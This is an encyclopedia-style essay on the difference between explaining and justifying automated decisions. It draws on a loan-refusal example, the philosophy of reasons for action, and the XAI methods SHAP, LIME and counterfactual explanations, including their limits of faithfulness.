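# Explanation and Justification of AI Decisions

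## Two questions about an automated decision

Explaining a decision means saying how it came about, while justifying it means saying why it was right, or at least acceptable, by some standard such as a law, a moral principle or a shared social expectation. Judges, doctors and loan officers have long had to do both. The difference has become a practical problem because banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies now rely on AI systems, and often nobody can follow how those systems work. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops methods meant to make the outputs of such systems understandable to people. The XAI literature uses "explanation" and "justification" in several incompatible ways.

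A loan application shows the difference. The applicant earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has two recent defaults on earlier debts. The bank enters these facts into a model, a mathematical procedure that turns information about a case (its inputs) into a prediction. The output is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the borrower will fail to repay. This applicant's score is 0.80, so if the estimate is accurate, about 80 in 100 borrowers like this one would default. The bank refuses anyone who scores above its threshold of 0.60, so it refuses this applicant. This case adapts a credit-scoring example from *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026).

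"Why was I refused?" can mean two things. The applicant may want to know what produced the 0.80. The answer is that developers trained the model on the records of past borrowers, and for this applicant the defaults and the low income raised the score while the stable job lowered it a little. (Methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate these contributions.) But the applicant could accept all of that and still want to know why a bank should turn such a person away. They might ask why the cutoff is 0.60 and not 0.85, or why old defaults should count against someone who missed payments during a short illness and has paid on time since.

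Tajouri and colleagues give a sample answer of each kind. In the explanation, the bank tells the applicant that the income is too low to cover the monthly instalments safely. In the justification, the bank says that its credit policy exists to keep people from taking on risks they cannot bear, that it based the income threshold on statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that applicants near the threshold can ask for another product or a fresh assessment. The justification fails if the policy is bad, even if the bank follows it exactly, whereas the explanation fails if it misreports the cause. The sample explanation comes close to misreporting it because it omits the two defaults, which raise the score more than the income does in the numerical version of the example.

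The questions of explanation and justification apply to both the model's score and the bank's cut-off. An explanation of the cut-off covers who chose 0.60, when, and on what evidence. The bank must also justify the score, as well as the cut-off, which means being able to say why it is fair to judge one person by the repayment records of others.

Strictly speaking, a model like this usually doesn't make the decision. Tajouri and colleagues point out that most so-called decision tools only recommend an action. A decision changes the situation, here by granting or withholding money. If a loan officer reads the 0.80 and is free to overrule it, the officer decides. If software turns the 0.80 into a letter of refusal without anyone reviewing it, the bank has automated the decision itself. Some legal rights to an explanation depend on this difference. A true account of the refusal therefore has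 to include what happened after the model produced its score, including the role of an officer who never overrules the model.

The account may also be hard to obtain. A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Even the developers of a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers cannot follow how it works. A lender can follow its own short scoring formula, but the formula is a black box to outsiders if the lender keeps it as a trade secret.

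### Four combinations

An institution can have an explanation without a justification, a justification without an explanation, both, or neither.

The bank would have both an explanation and a justification if its model were a short formula that anyone could read, it told the applicant what had raised the score, and it could show that borrowers who score above 0.60 default so often that lending to them mostly leaves them deeper in debt. The applicant would then know how the refusal came about and have a reason for it that a reasonable person could accept, even while disliking the result.

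Tajouri and colleagues give a hiring example of a decision that has an explanation but no justification. A company's software rejects every job applicant who lives outside one affluent neighbourhood. An engineer could fully explain any of these rejections in a sentence. The company says it hires locally to support the local economy, but the address may be a proxy (a measured quantity used in place of another) for wealth or ethnicity. Knowing exactly how the filter works does not justify it, and may even give a rejected applicant evidence for a complaint.

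The computer scientist Ed Felten listed complaints about algorithms that fit this pattern: confidentiality, complexity, unreasonableness and injustice. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) report his list in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review. Confidentiality and complexity hinder explanation, and publishing or simplifying the algorithm would remove them. Unreasonableness and injustice can remain after full disclosure, because a person may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how it fits with a legal or moral code.

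Medicine offers an example of justification without explanation. At a 2022 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Boris Babic of the University of Toronto observed that patients take prescription drugs without understanding how they work biologically. They rely on regulators to have made sure the drugs were properly scrutinized. The comparison with AI decisions is loose because, for many drugs, a pharmacologist could give the explanation the patient lacks. It fits best when a drug works in trials for reasons nobody knows.

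Babic's other example contains neither an explanation nor a justification. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says the decision rested on the prisoner's orange shirt. Orange shirts may well correlate with refusals, since prisoners wear them, but the shirt played no part in the judge's thinking and would not have justified detention if it had. Babic meant the example to illustrate methods that fit a reason to an output after the fact. The judge may have had excellent grounds, but a justification, like an explanation, is an account that somebody gives, and nobody has stated those grounds.

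### From expert systems to XAI

AI researchers ran into the distinction in the 1970s and 1980s, when their programs were still quite readable. They were building expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and the early explanation facilities printed the rules that a program had used. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, had a rule that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. MYCIN could display this rule but not justify it, because nothing in its model of diseases connected the valley with fungi. According to Mueller and colleagues, nobody considered this a defect at first, because any readable output was an advance and the designers expected doctors to follow the program's advice once experts had tested and certified it. The lack of justification began to matter when researchers tried to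 extend the rules or use them to teach students.

William Swartout made the gap a research problem. Swartout (1983) recounts in *XPLAIN* that, in the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows tried out the Digitalis Advisor, a program for dosing a heart drug that is poisonous in amounts only a little above the useful ones. Swartout recorded the questions they asked aloud. They asked about the program's method, such as how it calculated a target figure, but they also asked for justifications. One user wanted to know why the dose should go down temporarily, and Swartout, answering in the program's place, said that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could answer only the questions about method, which it did by translating its code into English. For a patient with high blood calcium, it would report that it had set a "factor of reduction"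 to 0.75, but it could not explain why high calcium called for a lower dose.

The programmers had used their knowledge of the reasons to write the program, but the program could run without that knowledge, just as a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the dosing program. It started from the abstract goal of administering digitalis and broke this into smaller and smaller steps. For each step it used a store of medical facts and a separate store of principles about how to treat patients, and it kept a record of the whole process. A doctor who typed "why?" when the new version requested a calcium level was told that high calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacemaking, which can set off a dangerous rhythm, so the system lowers the dose when calcium is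 high.

In XPLAIN, then, one record served both purposes, because the medical principle that justified a rule was also the source of that rule. A model that learns from data has no such record. Nobody wrote down a reason for the weight a credit model gives to a missed payment; the training procedure set that weight because it helped predict what past borrowers did.

Research on explanation declined from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, a period that Mueller and colleagues call the "explainability winter", before learned models revived it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, noted that early systems could produce a trace of their inference steps, while the newer and more effective ones were opaque. The resulting four-year programme began in 2017. DARPA wanted users to be able to understand AI systems,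 trust them to the right degree and manage them. Its examples of users were an intelligence analyst and the test operator of an autonomous system, who need to know when to rely on a machine. A loan applicant, by contrast, is a decision subject, the person a decision is about, and wants a reason to accept the result. DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, although such explanations may be false.

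The year after the call, Biran and Cotton (2017) used both words in the title of a survey, *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. Miller (2018) adopted their definitions in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of relevant work in philosophy and psychology. On these definitions, a model is interpretable to the degree that an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A justification gives reasons why the decision is good, and it need not describe how the decision was made. Miller also reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why" has two senses, "how come" and "what for". Planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody designed them that way for a purpose. Asking "what for" is closer to asking for a justification but is not the same, since people can have bad purposes. Philosophers therefore distinguish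 several kinds of reason.

The field has been slow to act on the distinction in explanations for decision subjects. Kolářová and Schmude (2025) object in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that current approaches still focus on describing how a system works.

### Rival uses of the two words

Many writers do not distinguish explanation from justification. *Asking Why in AI* opens with the common definition of an explanation as a reason or justification for an action or belief. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) found that some authors in the technical literature treat the words as synonyms, some treat justification as a sub-theme of explanation, and some keep them as two categories.

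Swartout is among those who treat justification as a kind of explanation, one that tells why a system's actions are reasonable given the principles of its field. This fits ordinary speech, because a justification does answer a why-question. It fits the hiring case poorly, because the talk of supporting the local economy would count as an explanation of rejections that may have come about for another reason. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) instead makes explanation a part of justification. In that paper, an explanation picks out the main factors behind a decision, and a justification adds why the decision is right and just. This fits a court judgment, in which the court normally sets out the facts it relies on before defending the outcome, but it does not fit the drug that works for unknown reasons.

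Writers sometimes reverse the two terms. Mueller and colleagues write that early systems showed users the justification but not the explanation, and they credit Swartout's *XPLAIN* with identifying the difference. Swartout's own wording was that such systems could explain what they did but could not justify it.

Other authors use "justification" with some suspicion. Zhou and Joachims (2023) reserve the word for accounts given by a decision-maker with a motive to defend whatever it decided, and contrast these with good-faith descriptions of the system. Mueller and colleagues are similarly wary of appeals to authority, since telling users that the best physicians in the country contributed to a program may get them to adopt it without teaching them anything about its limits. These are fair warnings about how institutions behave, but defining "justification" this way would leave no word for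 an honest and sound defence of a decision.

The usage in the following sections is closest to that of *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), which equates explanations with the actual reasons for a decision and justifications with good reasons for it. From here on, an explanation is a true account of how a decision came about, so a false account fails as an explanation however persuasive it is. A justification is an account of why a decision was right or acceptable by some standard, and anyone who offers one should name the standard. Neither is a type of the other, but a single statement can be both when the facts that produced a decision are also good grounds for it.

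A rationalisation is a stated reason that sounds good but did not produce the decision. Suppose the bank had refused the applicant because of a postcode, then cited the two defaults in its letter. The letter would be a rationalisation, even though two recent defaults might have been a good reason to refuse.

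## Reasons that explain an action and reasons that justify it

The word "reason" can mean either what favours an action or what led to it. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of their postcode and then cites two defaults, the defaults may count in favour of refusing, but they are not why the bank refused. Philosophers of action distinguish these two senses, and some writers on AI now use their terms.

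### Three kinds of reason

A normative reason is a fact that, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent acted on. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the action happened, whether or not the agent acted on it. Maria Alvarez and others have defended this threefold division, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates with Shakespeare's *Othello*.

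Othello kills his wife, Desdemona, after Iago convinces him that she has been unfaithful. Othello has no normative reason to kill her, because she is innocent, and even infidelity would hardly have been such a reason. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, since that is what he thinks about as he decides. The affair never happened, so it cannot explain the killing. The explanatory reason is that Othello believes it happened. His jealousy also helps to explain the killing, although he does not treat it as a reason to kill her.

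Motivating and explanatory reasons can differ even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose an officer had refused the loan applicant without using a model. The applicant's two defaults might favour refusal and also be the officer's reason for refusing. If three other borrowers had defaulted that week and made the officer nervous, that would help explain the refusal, even if the officer never treated it as a reason to refuse.

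The same fact can both motivate an action and justify it. Alvarez's earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a government that taxes sugary drinks. If the tax will reduce child obesity, that is a reason in favour of introducing it, and it may also be the government's reason for doing so. But some ministers might back the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The tax may still benefit children just as much, but that benefit is not why those ministers backed it.

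Jonathan Dancy holds that the example involves a single notion of a reason rather than two sorts of reason. People use that notion to answer two questions: what moved the agent, and whether it was a good reason. The fall in obesity can answer both questions, while the shares answer only the first.

An older view treated normative reasons as facts about the world and motivating reasons as states of mind. Donald Davidson's influential 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", defined an agent's reason as a desire or similar attitude together with a belief, and held that the pair causes the action. Philosophers call the claim that motivating reasons are mental states "psychologism". Dancy objected that psychologism would make it impossible to act for a good reason, because the reason to take an umbrella is the rain, which is not a state of mind. Psychologism is now a minority view, according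 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partly because people deliberate about the world and seldom about their own beliefs. Most accounts still hold that a consideration can motivate only an agent who believes or knows it, which makes it harder to find motivating reasons in a machine.

*Explaining Reasons* takes the idea of a single notion further. It proposes that "reason" always means an explanation of why something is so, and that a normative reason explains why acting would be good in some way. This helps make sense of Swartout's treatment of justification as a kind of explanation. If the proposal is right, a justification explains what is good about the refusal, but it still doesn't explain how the refusal came about.

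A single normative reason rarely settles what to do. Someone can have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone else. Similarly, the applicant's defaults count against lending, and the stable job counts in favour. A letter that mentions only the defaults gives a reason for refusing the loan, but a justification would have to show that this reason outweighed the reasons for lending.

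### What the decision-maker did not know

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's normative reasons depend on what that person knows. Bernard Williams imagined someone who orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks the same. Objectivists say this person has no reason to drink it, because only the facts count. Perspectivists say the person does, because it is reasonable to believe that the glass contains gin.

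Perspectivists point out that people rarely know all the relevant facts and often act sensibly anyway. Judith Thomson gives an example that makes their view attractive, in which flipping your light switch will, by a coincidence nobody could foresee, cause a flash next door that badly burns your neighbour. It seems harsh to conclude that you ought not to turn on your light. Objectivists can reply with J. L. Austin's distinction between a justification, which shows that the act was right, and an excuse, which admits that it was wrong but pleads something like ignorance. On this view, a host who unknowingly serves a poisoned cake has an excellent excuse, but serving it was still wrong. Some philosophers accept both verdicts and distinguish what someone ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they know.

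Suppose the two defaults on the applicant's file belong to someone else with the same name, and the bank had no way of knowing this. A perspectivist could say that the bank was justified in refusing at the time, while an objectivist would say that the refusal was never justified but the bank has an excuse. Both can agree that the bank should reconsider the case once it learns of the mix-up. The objectivist's wording is more useful to a decision subject because it distinguishes "we did our best with the file we had" from "you were a person we should have refused". Perspectivists also have to say whose perspective counts when a model relies on a pattern that nobody at the bank has noticed.

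### Discovery, justification and basing

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which covers how a scientist arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which covers what supports it. The standard illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its tail. The evidence for the structure came from how benzene behaves, not from the daydream. Reichenbach thought that philosophers assessing a theory should consider only the evidence for it.

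In much of machine learning, the way a model is produced is separate from the evidence that supports its outputs. A training procedure sets a credit model's weights by adjusting them repeatedly, and testers then check the scores against the outcomes of borrowers whose records were not used in training. If about 80 in 100 of the people who score 0.80 default, the scores near that level have good support, even if the training procedure reached the weights in a strange way.

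Reichenbach's distinction differs in two ways from the one between explaining and justifying a decision. His "justification" concerns whether a claim is well supported, not whether an act is right, so a successful test supports the 0.80 but does not settle whether the bank should refuse people at 0.60. His "discovery" covers the origin of an idea, but an explanation of the refusal must also cover what happened to this applicant's file, perhaps years after the training ended. The analogy is also limited because a theory about benzene is no worse for having come from a daydream, while a refusal that came from hostility to the applicant's ethnic group may wrong the applicant even if a fair-minded bank would have refused too.

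Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, makes a second distinction, between propositional and doxastic justification. Someone has propositional justification for a belief if they have good grounds for it, whether or not they hold the belief on those grounds. They have doxastic justification if they do hold it on those grounds. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt but believes the defendant is guilty because of his tattoos has propositional but not doxastic justification. Epistemologists call the missing link between the evidence and the juror's belief the basing relation.

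Philosophers disagree about what it means for a belief to be based on a ground. On causal accounts, a belief is based on a ground if the ground produces or sustains it. These accounts have to exclude cases where the ground causes the belief by accident, such as when evidence shocks a juror so much that he faints, hits his head and wakes up convinced. Other accounts require the believer to take the ground as supporting the belief. A machine could satisfy a simple causal account far more easily than one with this requirement.

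Applied to decisions rather than beliefs, the distinction is between two claims that are easy to confuse: that a good reason exists for a decision, and that someone made the decision for that reason. The bank that refuses an applicant because of a postcode can truthfully say that the defaults are a good reason to refuse, but not that it refused because of them. Both claims concern justification, so this distinction differs from the one between explanation and justification. But the second claim includes an explanation, because nobody can show that a decision was based on good grounds without showing what it was based on.

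Even acting on the right fact may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who runs into a burning house because a child is trapped inside, but who cares only about the praise and reward that will follow. The rescuer acts on the fact that matters, but not for the reason it matters. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give a cruder case, in which a person rightly donates to Doctors Without Borders, but does so because most doctors have brown eyes, which is no reason to donate.

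Knoks and Slavkovik consider agents built by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They worry that the only justification such an agent can give for its actions is that it maximized the reward. That justification would be the same whether the program had learned to respond to dying patients or to eye colour, provided that both earned the same reward in training.

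### Whether an AI system can have motivating reasons

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether explanations of AI should be modeled on humans' explanatory reasons or their motivating reasons, given that AI systems presumably lack mental states. If motivating reasons are mental states, as psychologism holds, a system without mental states has none. Even if psychologism is false, such a system may still lack motivating reasons, because an agent normally has to believe or know a consideration to act on it.

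The fullest case for motivating reasons in AI comes from Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Their example is a personnel manager, Herbert, who uses a system that ranks job applicants. Herbert places one applicant, April, in his top three, and the system leaves her out. His grounds are good but not conclusive, and the system has a good reputation, so he cannot tell who is right without learning what the system relied on. (Baum and colleagues also argue that he cannot otherwise be responsible for the outcome.)

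According to Baum and colleagues, Herbert needs the system's motivating reasons rather than its normative reasons, because the system may be wrong. People eat spinach in the mistaken belief that it is a good source of iron, and that belief is still their reason for eating it. A motivating reason is normally something the agent sees as favouring the action, but Baum and colleagues drop the requirement of awareness. They count information as a system's motivating reason if it plays the right part in determining the output. They also loosen the definition of "reasoning", so that a system reasons if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when given certain premises.

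This functional account lets them sort Herbert's possible disagreements with the system. In a disagreement of fact, Herbert and the system have different information, for instance about how much relevant work experience April has, and Herbert can check the information. In a disagreement of relation, they accept the same facts but treat them differently. For example, both may know that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as a disabler, a fact that stops her Yale degree from counting in her favour, and also as a reason against hiring her, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

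Baum and colleagues add that a counterfactual explanation, which tells Herbert what would have changed the result, may not be enough. If he learns only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he cannot tell whether the bribe cancelled the value of the degree, counted against her, or did both. Further tests could separate the first two possibilities. Suppose the system gives otherwise identical candidates 50 points without a Yale degree and 70 with one, and gives April, who has the degree and the bribe, 50. Someone could then enter a candidate whose mother offered a bribe that Yale turned down. A score of 50 would mean that the bribe only cancels the degree, and a score of 30 would mean that it counts against the candidate. So the difference between a disabler and a reason against can correspond to a real difference in how a system behaves. However, a sceptic could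 accept the test and describe the result as two causes that interact.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles to finding a system's reasons. A system may have learned its task as people learn to ride a bicycle, without anything that deserves to be called a decision process. Its reasons may also be spread across thousands of artificial neurons, or be too complicated for people to grasp. They reply that explanations of human action are also useful approximations of something far more complex, and that people usually cite only one or two of their reasons. For a machine, one could build a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations in similar cases and attribute reasons to that model. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* defends a similar trade-off, arguing that XAI is broadly right to put explanations that people can interpret ahead of complete ones. However,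 the simpler model's reasons may not be those of the system that made the recommendation.

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, a later work, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them. The 2022 paper contains the related idea that a system that works well responds to facts that really are normative reasons, across many situations and not by luck. This fairly describes a good hiring system. But a thermostat also responds reliably to a fact that favours turning on the heating, and few people would say it has a reason, so having a reason must take more than reliability.

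### The case that only causes are present

Graff (2025) replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Graff divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits XAI.

Theories in the first family hold that a reason explanation identifies the causes of an action or the dispositions behind it. A person's motivating reason involves a normative attitude, because the person treats a consideration as counting in favour of the act. Graff objects that it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to such an attitude. Theories in the second family hold that a reason explanation interprets the action and shows it in a positive light from the agent's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation has to assume that the agent has recognisable beliefs and concerns, and should be able to answer further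 questions about why the agent cared. A loan officer can say that past defaults matter because people who struggled to repay before may struggle again, and that this matters because the bank does not want to lose money or ruin its customers. For a credit model, the explanation ends with the fact that giving defaults this weight improved predictions about past borrowers.

Baum and colleagues can reply that they dropped the requirement of awareness at the start. To that extent, the dispute is about how broadly one can use the phrase "motivating reason". But Graff also raises a practical concern, that talk of a model's reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on it too much. If Herbert hears that the system rejected April for her lack of work experience, he may assume that it cares about competence, as a colleague would, and would therefore give sensible credit for an unusual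 career. The weight on "years of experience" doesn't support that assumption. This seems a good reason to describe systems that only score or rank people in terms of causes instead.

People's stated reasons may not explain their choices either. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports experiments in which people chose among identical items, tended to pick the one on the right, and then cited some superior feature of it. Several researchers have concluded that human decision-making is as opaque as AI, and that simplified reasons should therefore be acceptable from both. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* counters that people who give reasons tend to regulate their conduct to fit them, while AI explanation systems do not. A loan officer who tells an applicant that two defaults led to the refusal has some incentive to treat the next applicant with two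 defaults the same way. A separate program that writes explanations for a credit model, by contrast, does not change the model.

Developers could try to close that gap. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) interprets each neuron in a network as a reason that supports certain propositions. Intervening on the network in line with these reasons changed its behaviour as expected, and further training could strengthen the reasons. This gives the word "reason" a testable but different meaning, because a neuron that supports the proposition "this borrower will default" is closer to evidence than to someone's reason for refusing a loan.

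Graff's argument concerns black-box models and the methods for explaining them, but certain planning programs contain explicit counterparts of beliefs, desires and intentions, as *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes. The paper argues that there are good grounds to view some AI systems as intentional agents, and that explaining an agent's behaviour by its intentions presupposes that it had options to choose from. The credit model fits this account poorly, because it returns a number and the bank chooses whether to lend.

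Language models are harder to classify. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that current ones are arguably somewhat responsive to reasons. Its standard is weak, requiring only that an agent have a mechanism that, in at least some alternative scenario, can recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. A sceptic will ask what "recognise" means for a language model, which brings back the question of whether a functional role is enough.

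*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the intention with which an agent acts. The definition uses a structural causal influence model, a mathematical description of how an agent's decisions and goals relate to other events. The paper applies it to infer the intentions of language models and reinforcement-learning agents from their behaviour. The definition ties intention to the reasons for which an agent chooses its decision. But an intention is what an agent aims at, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count aims as motivating reasons. A loan applicant who knows that a system aims to reduce defaults still does not know which facts in the file led to the refusal.

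### What would be left of explanation

If the sceptics are right, AI decisions can still be explained, because explanatory reasons do not require an agent with a point of view. For example, corrosion can be the reason a bridge collapsed. "The model scored the applicant at 0.80 because of the two defaults" would then be a causal claim, which someone could test by removing the defaults and checking how the score changes.

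A causal account still has to be informative. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, consider a bank that tells a rejected applicant that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'". This may be a reason why the refusal happened, but they compare it to telling a child "Because I said so". In their view, a useful explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question and enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, but it need only be approximately true. That is reasonable for a rounded figure or a shortened list of factors, as long as the bank doesn't present the approximation as the whole account.

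The partial overlap with justification would disappear. When a person gives a motivating reason, the hearer learns what that person saw in favour of the act, which is at least the beginning of a defence. Baum and colleagues therefore place motivating reasons where explanation and justification overlap. A list of causes can show that the defaults raised the score, but it doesn't defend the decision. Someone still has to argue that defaults should count against an applicant, and that these defaults should count as much as they did.

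Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also want to separate explanation from justification, and they give the example of a blood donor. John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows that the blood service will test it. He could have been tested by his doctor without putting anyone else at risk, but he cannot be bothered to go. His motive explains what he did but does not justify it. Babic and colleagues hold that the motivating reasons of complex models cannot be accessed, and that common methods for producing explanations afterwards are supposed to provide such reasons but do not. Graff takes the more radical view that the models have no motivating reasons. On that view, though, the methods could still succeed at describing causes.

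The question of whether a decision was made for a good reason would also change. For the model's part in the refusal, an applicant could ask only whether a fact influenced the score, and could still object that a postcode had. To learn about motives, the applicant would have to ask the people at the bank who decided whether to include postcodes and who set the cut-off at 0.60, because they had motivating reasons for those choices.

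## What technical explanations reveal about a decision

Even if a credit model has no motives, an applicant can ask which facts in their file affected the score, and by how much. When nobody can tell this from the model itself, computer scientists usually answer with a post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain an output after the model has produced it. The best-known methods, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, all feed altered inputs to the model and use the outputs to work out which facts mattered.

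### SHAP

SHAP relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the result of joint effort. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. Alice has a better customer rating than Bob, so riding alone would cost her 10 dollars and him 15. A shared ride costs 20 whoever books it. If Alice books first, she adds 10 dollars to the bill and Bob adds 10. If Bob books first, he adds 15 and Alice adds 5. The Shapley value averages what each person adds over the two orders, so Alice owes (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob owes (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50, which add up to the full fare of 20.

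Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to models by treating the features (inputs such as income) as the passengers and the prediction as the fare. SHAP starts from a base value, the output to expect before anything is known about the applicant. It reveals the features one at a time, notes how far each one moves the expected output, and averages over every possible order. Tajouri and colleagues give these figures for the loan applicant:

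0.40 (base) + 0.30 (two defaults) + 0.20 (income of 900 euros) − 0.10 (stable job) = 0.80

The order matters because features interact. Suppose that revealing the income first adds 0.15 and the defaults then add 0.35, while in the opposite order the defaults add 0.25 and the income then adds 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives 0.20 for income and 0.30 for the defaults, as in the sum. SHAP compares the applicant with borrowers in general, some of whom have defaults too, so the 0.30 doesn't measure the difference that a clean record would have made. The bank might still have refused the same person without the defaults, even though subtracting 0.30 from 0.80 gives 0.50, which is under its cut-off of 0.60.

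Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of this additive kind meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, an absent feature contributes zero, and a feature's share never shrinks when a change to the model increases that feature's effect. But an exact calculation has to consider every combination of features, and 30 features have more than a billion combinations. Software therefore estimates the values, often by assuming that the features are independent of one another. This can mean running the model on people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* points out that models trained on the same data give different outputs for such cases, even when they perform equally well on ordinary ones.

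The result also depends on the comparison group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that contributions can add up exactly even if the bank compared the applicant with the wrong people. Grouping features also makes the explanation less specific, since a large contribution from "revolving credit" could reflect a high card balance or merely a low credit limit.

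### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the one being explained. For the loan applicant, LIME would make thousands of altered copies of the file, perhaps with an income of 950 euros or with one default instead of two, then run each copy through the bank's model and record the score. It would then fit a short linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the real file. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, defaults get a coefficient of 0.7, income −0.3 and age 0.2, so defaults raise the score most.

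The formula approximates the model only for cases close to the applicant's. Babic and colleagues compare it to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and departs from it elsewhere. A second refused applicant would therefore get different coefficients from the same model. They conclude that LIME rationalises decisions, which seems too strong where the formula fits well. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which features mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of those features. They acknowledge that a model may curve so sharply, even close to the case being explained, that no linear formula describes it faithfully, but whoever runs LIME can measure and report how well the formula fits.

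### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the file that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. A search program looks for the smallest change to the file that gets the desired result. In the running case, a counterfactual might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned at least 1,200 euros a month and had no defaults in the past year.

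The answer can change completely depending on how "close" is defined. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam (the LSAT), then calculated what each student would have needed for an average prediction. With a plain measure of distance, the results included absurd earlier grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. When they adjusted the measure for how much each feature normally varies, the grades stayed the same and the exam score changed. For one Black student, the result was an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28 and a change of race to white.

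What a counterfactual should include also depends on its purpose. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* observes that a counterfactual meant as advice should leave out age, because nobody can become younger. One meant to help people challenge a decision should include it, since it may reveal age discrimination.

### What the sum leaves unsaid

Even if the bank sends the applicant the full SHAP sum and every figure is accurate, the sum doesn't show why the cut-off is 0.60 or why it is acceptable to count defaults. The same four numbers would have led to a loan at a cut-off of 0.85, and a model would also add 0.30 for a postcode or a religion if that improved its predictions.

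The sum also doesn't show whether the data were sound. If the defaults belong to someone else with the same name, SHAP still returns 0.30, because it describes how the model treated the file. The training records can also be faulty. A bank sees repayment only from people it lent to, so its records contain little information about the people earlier loan officers turned away. The base of 0.40 is also oddly high, since an ordinary lender would soon go out of business if 40 in every 100 of its loans defaulted. Perhaps the developers deliberately included extra defaulters in the training data, which is common practice. If they did and didn't correct for it afterwards, the 0.80 overstates the applicant's risk.

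### Faithfulness

All of that assumes the explanation is accurate. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no post hoc explanation of a black box can be completely faithful. If it were, the bank could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the people who receive it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

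An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but be wrong about how the model reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, "the tool scored you higher because you are Black" would be a false explanation, though COMPAS could still be unfair.

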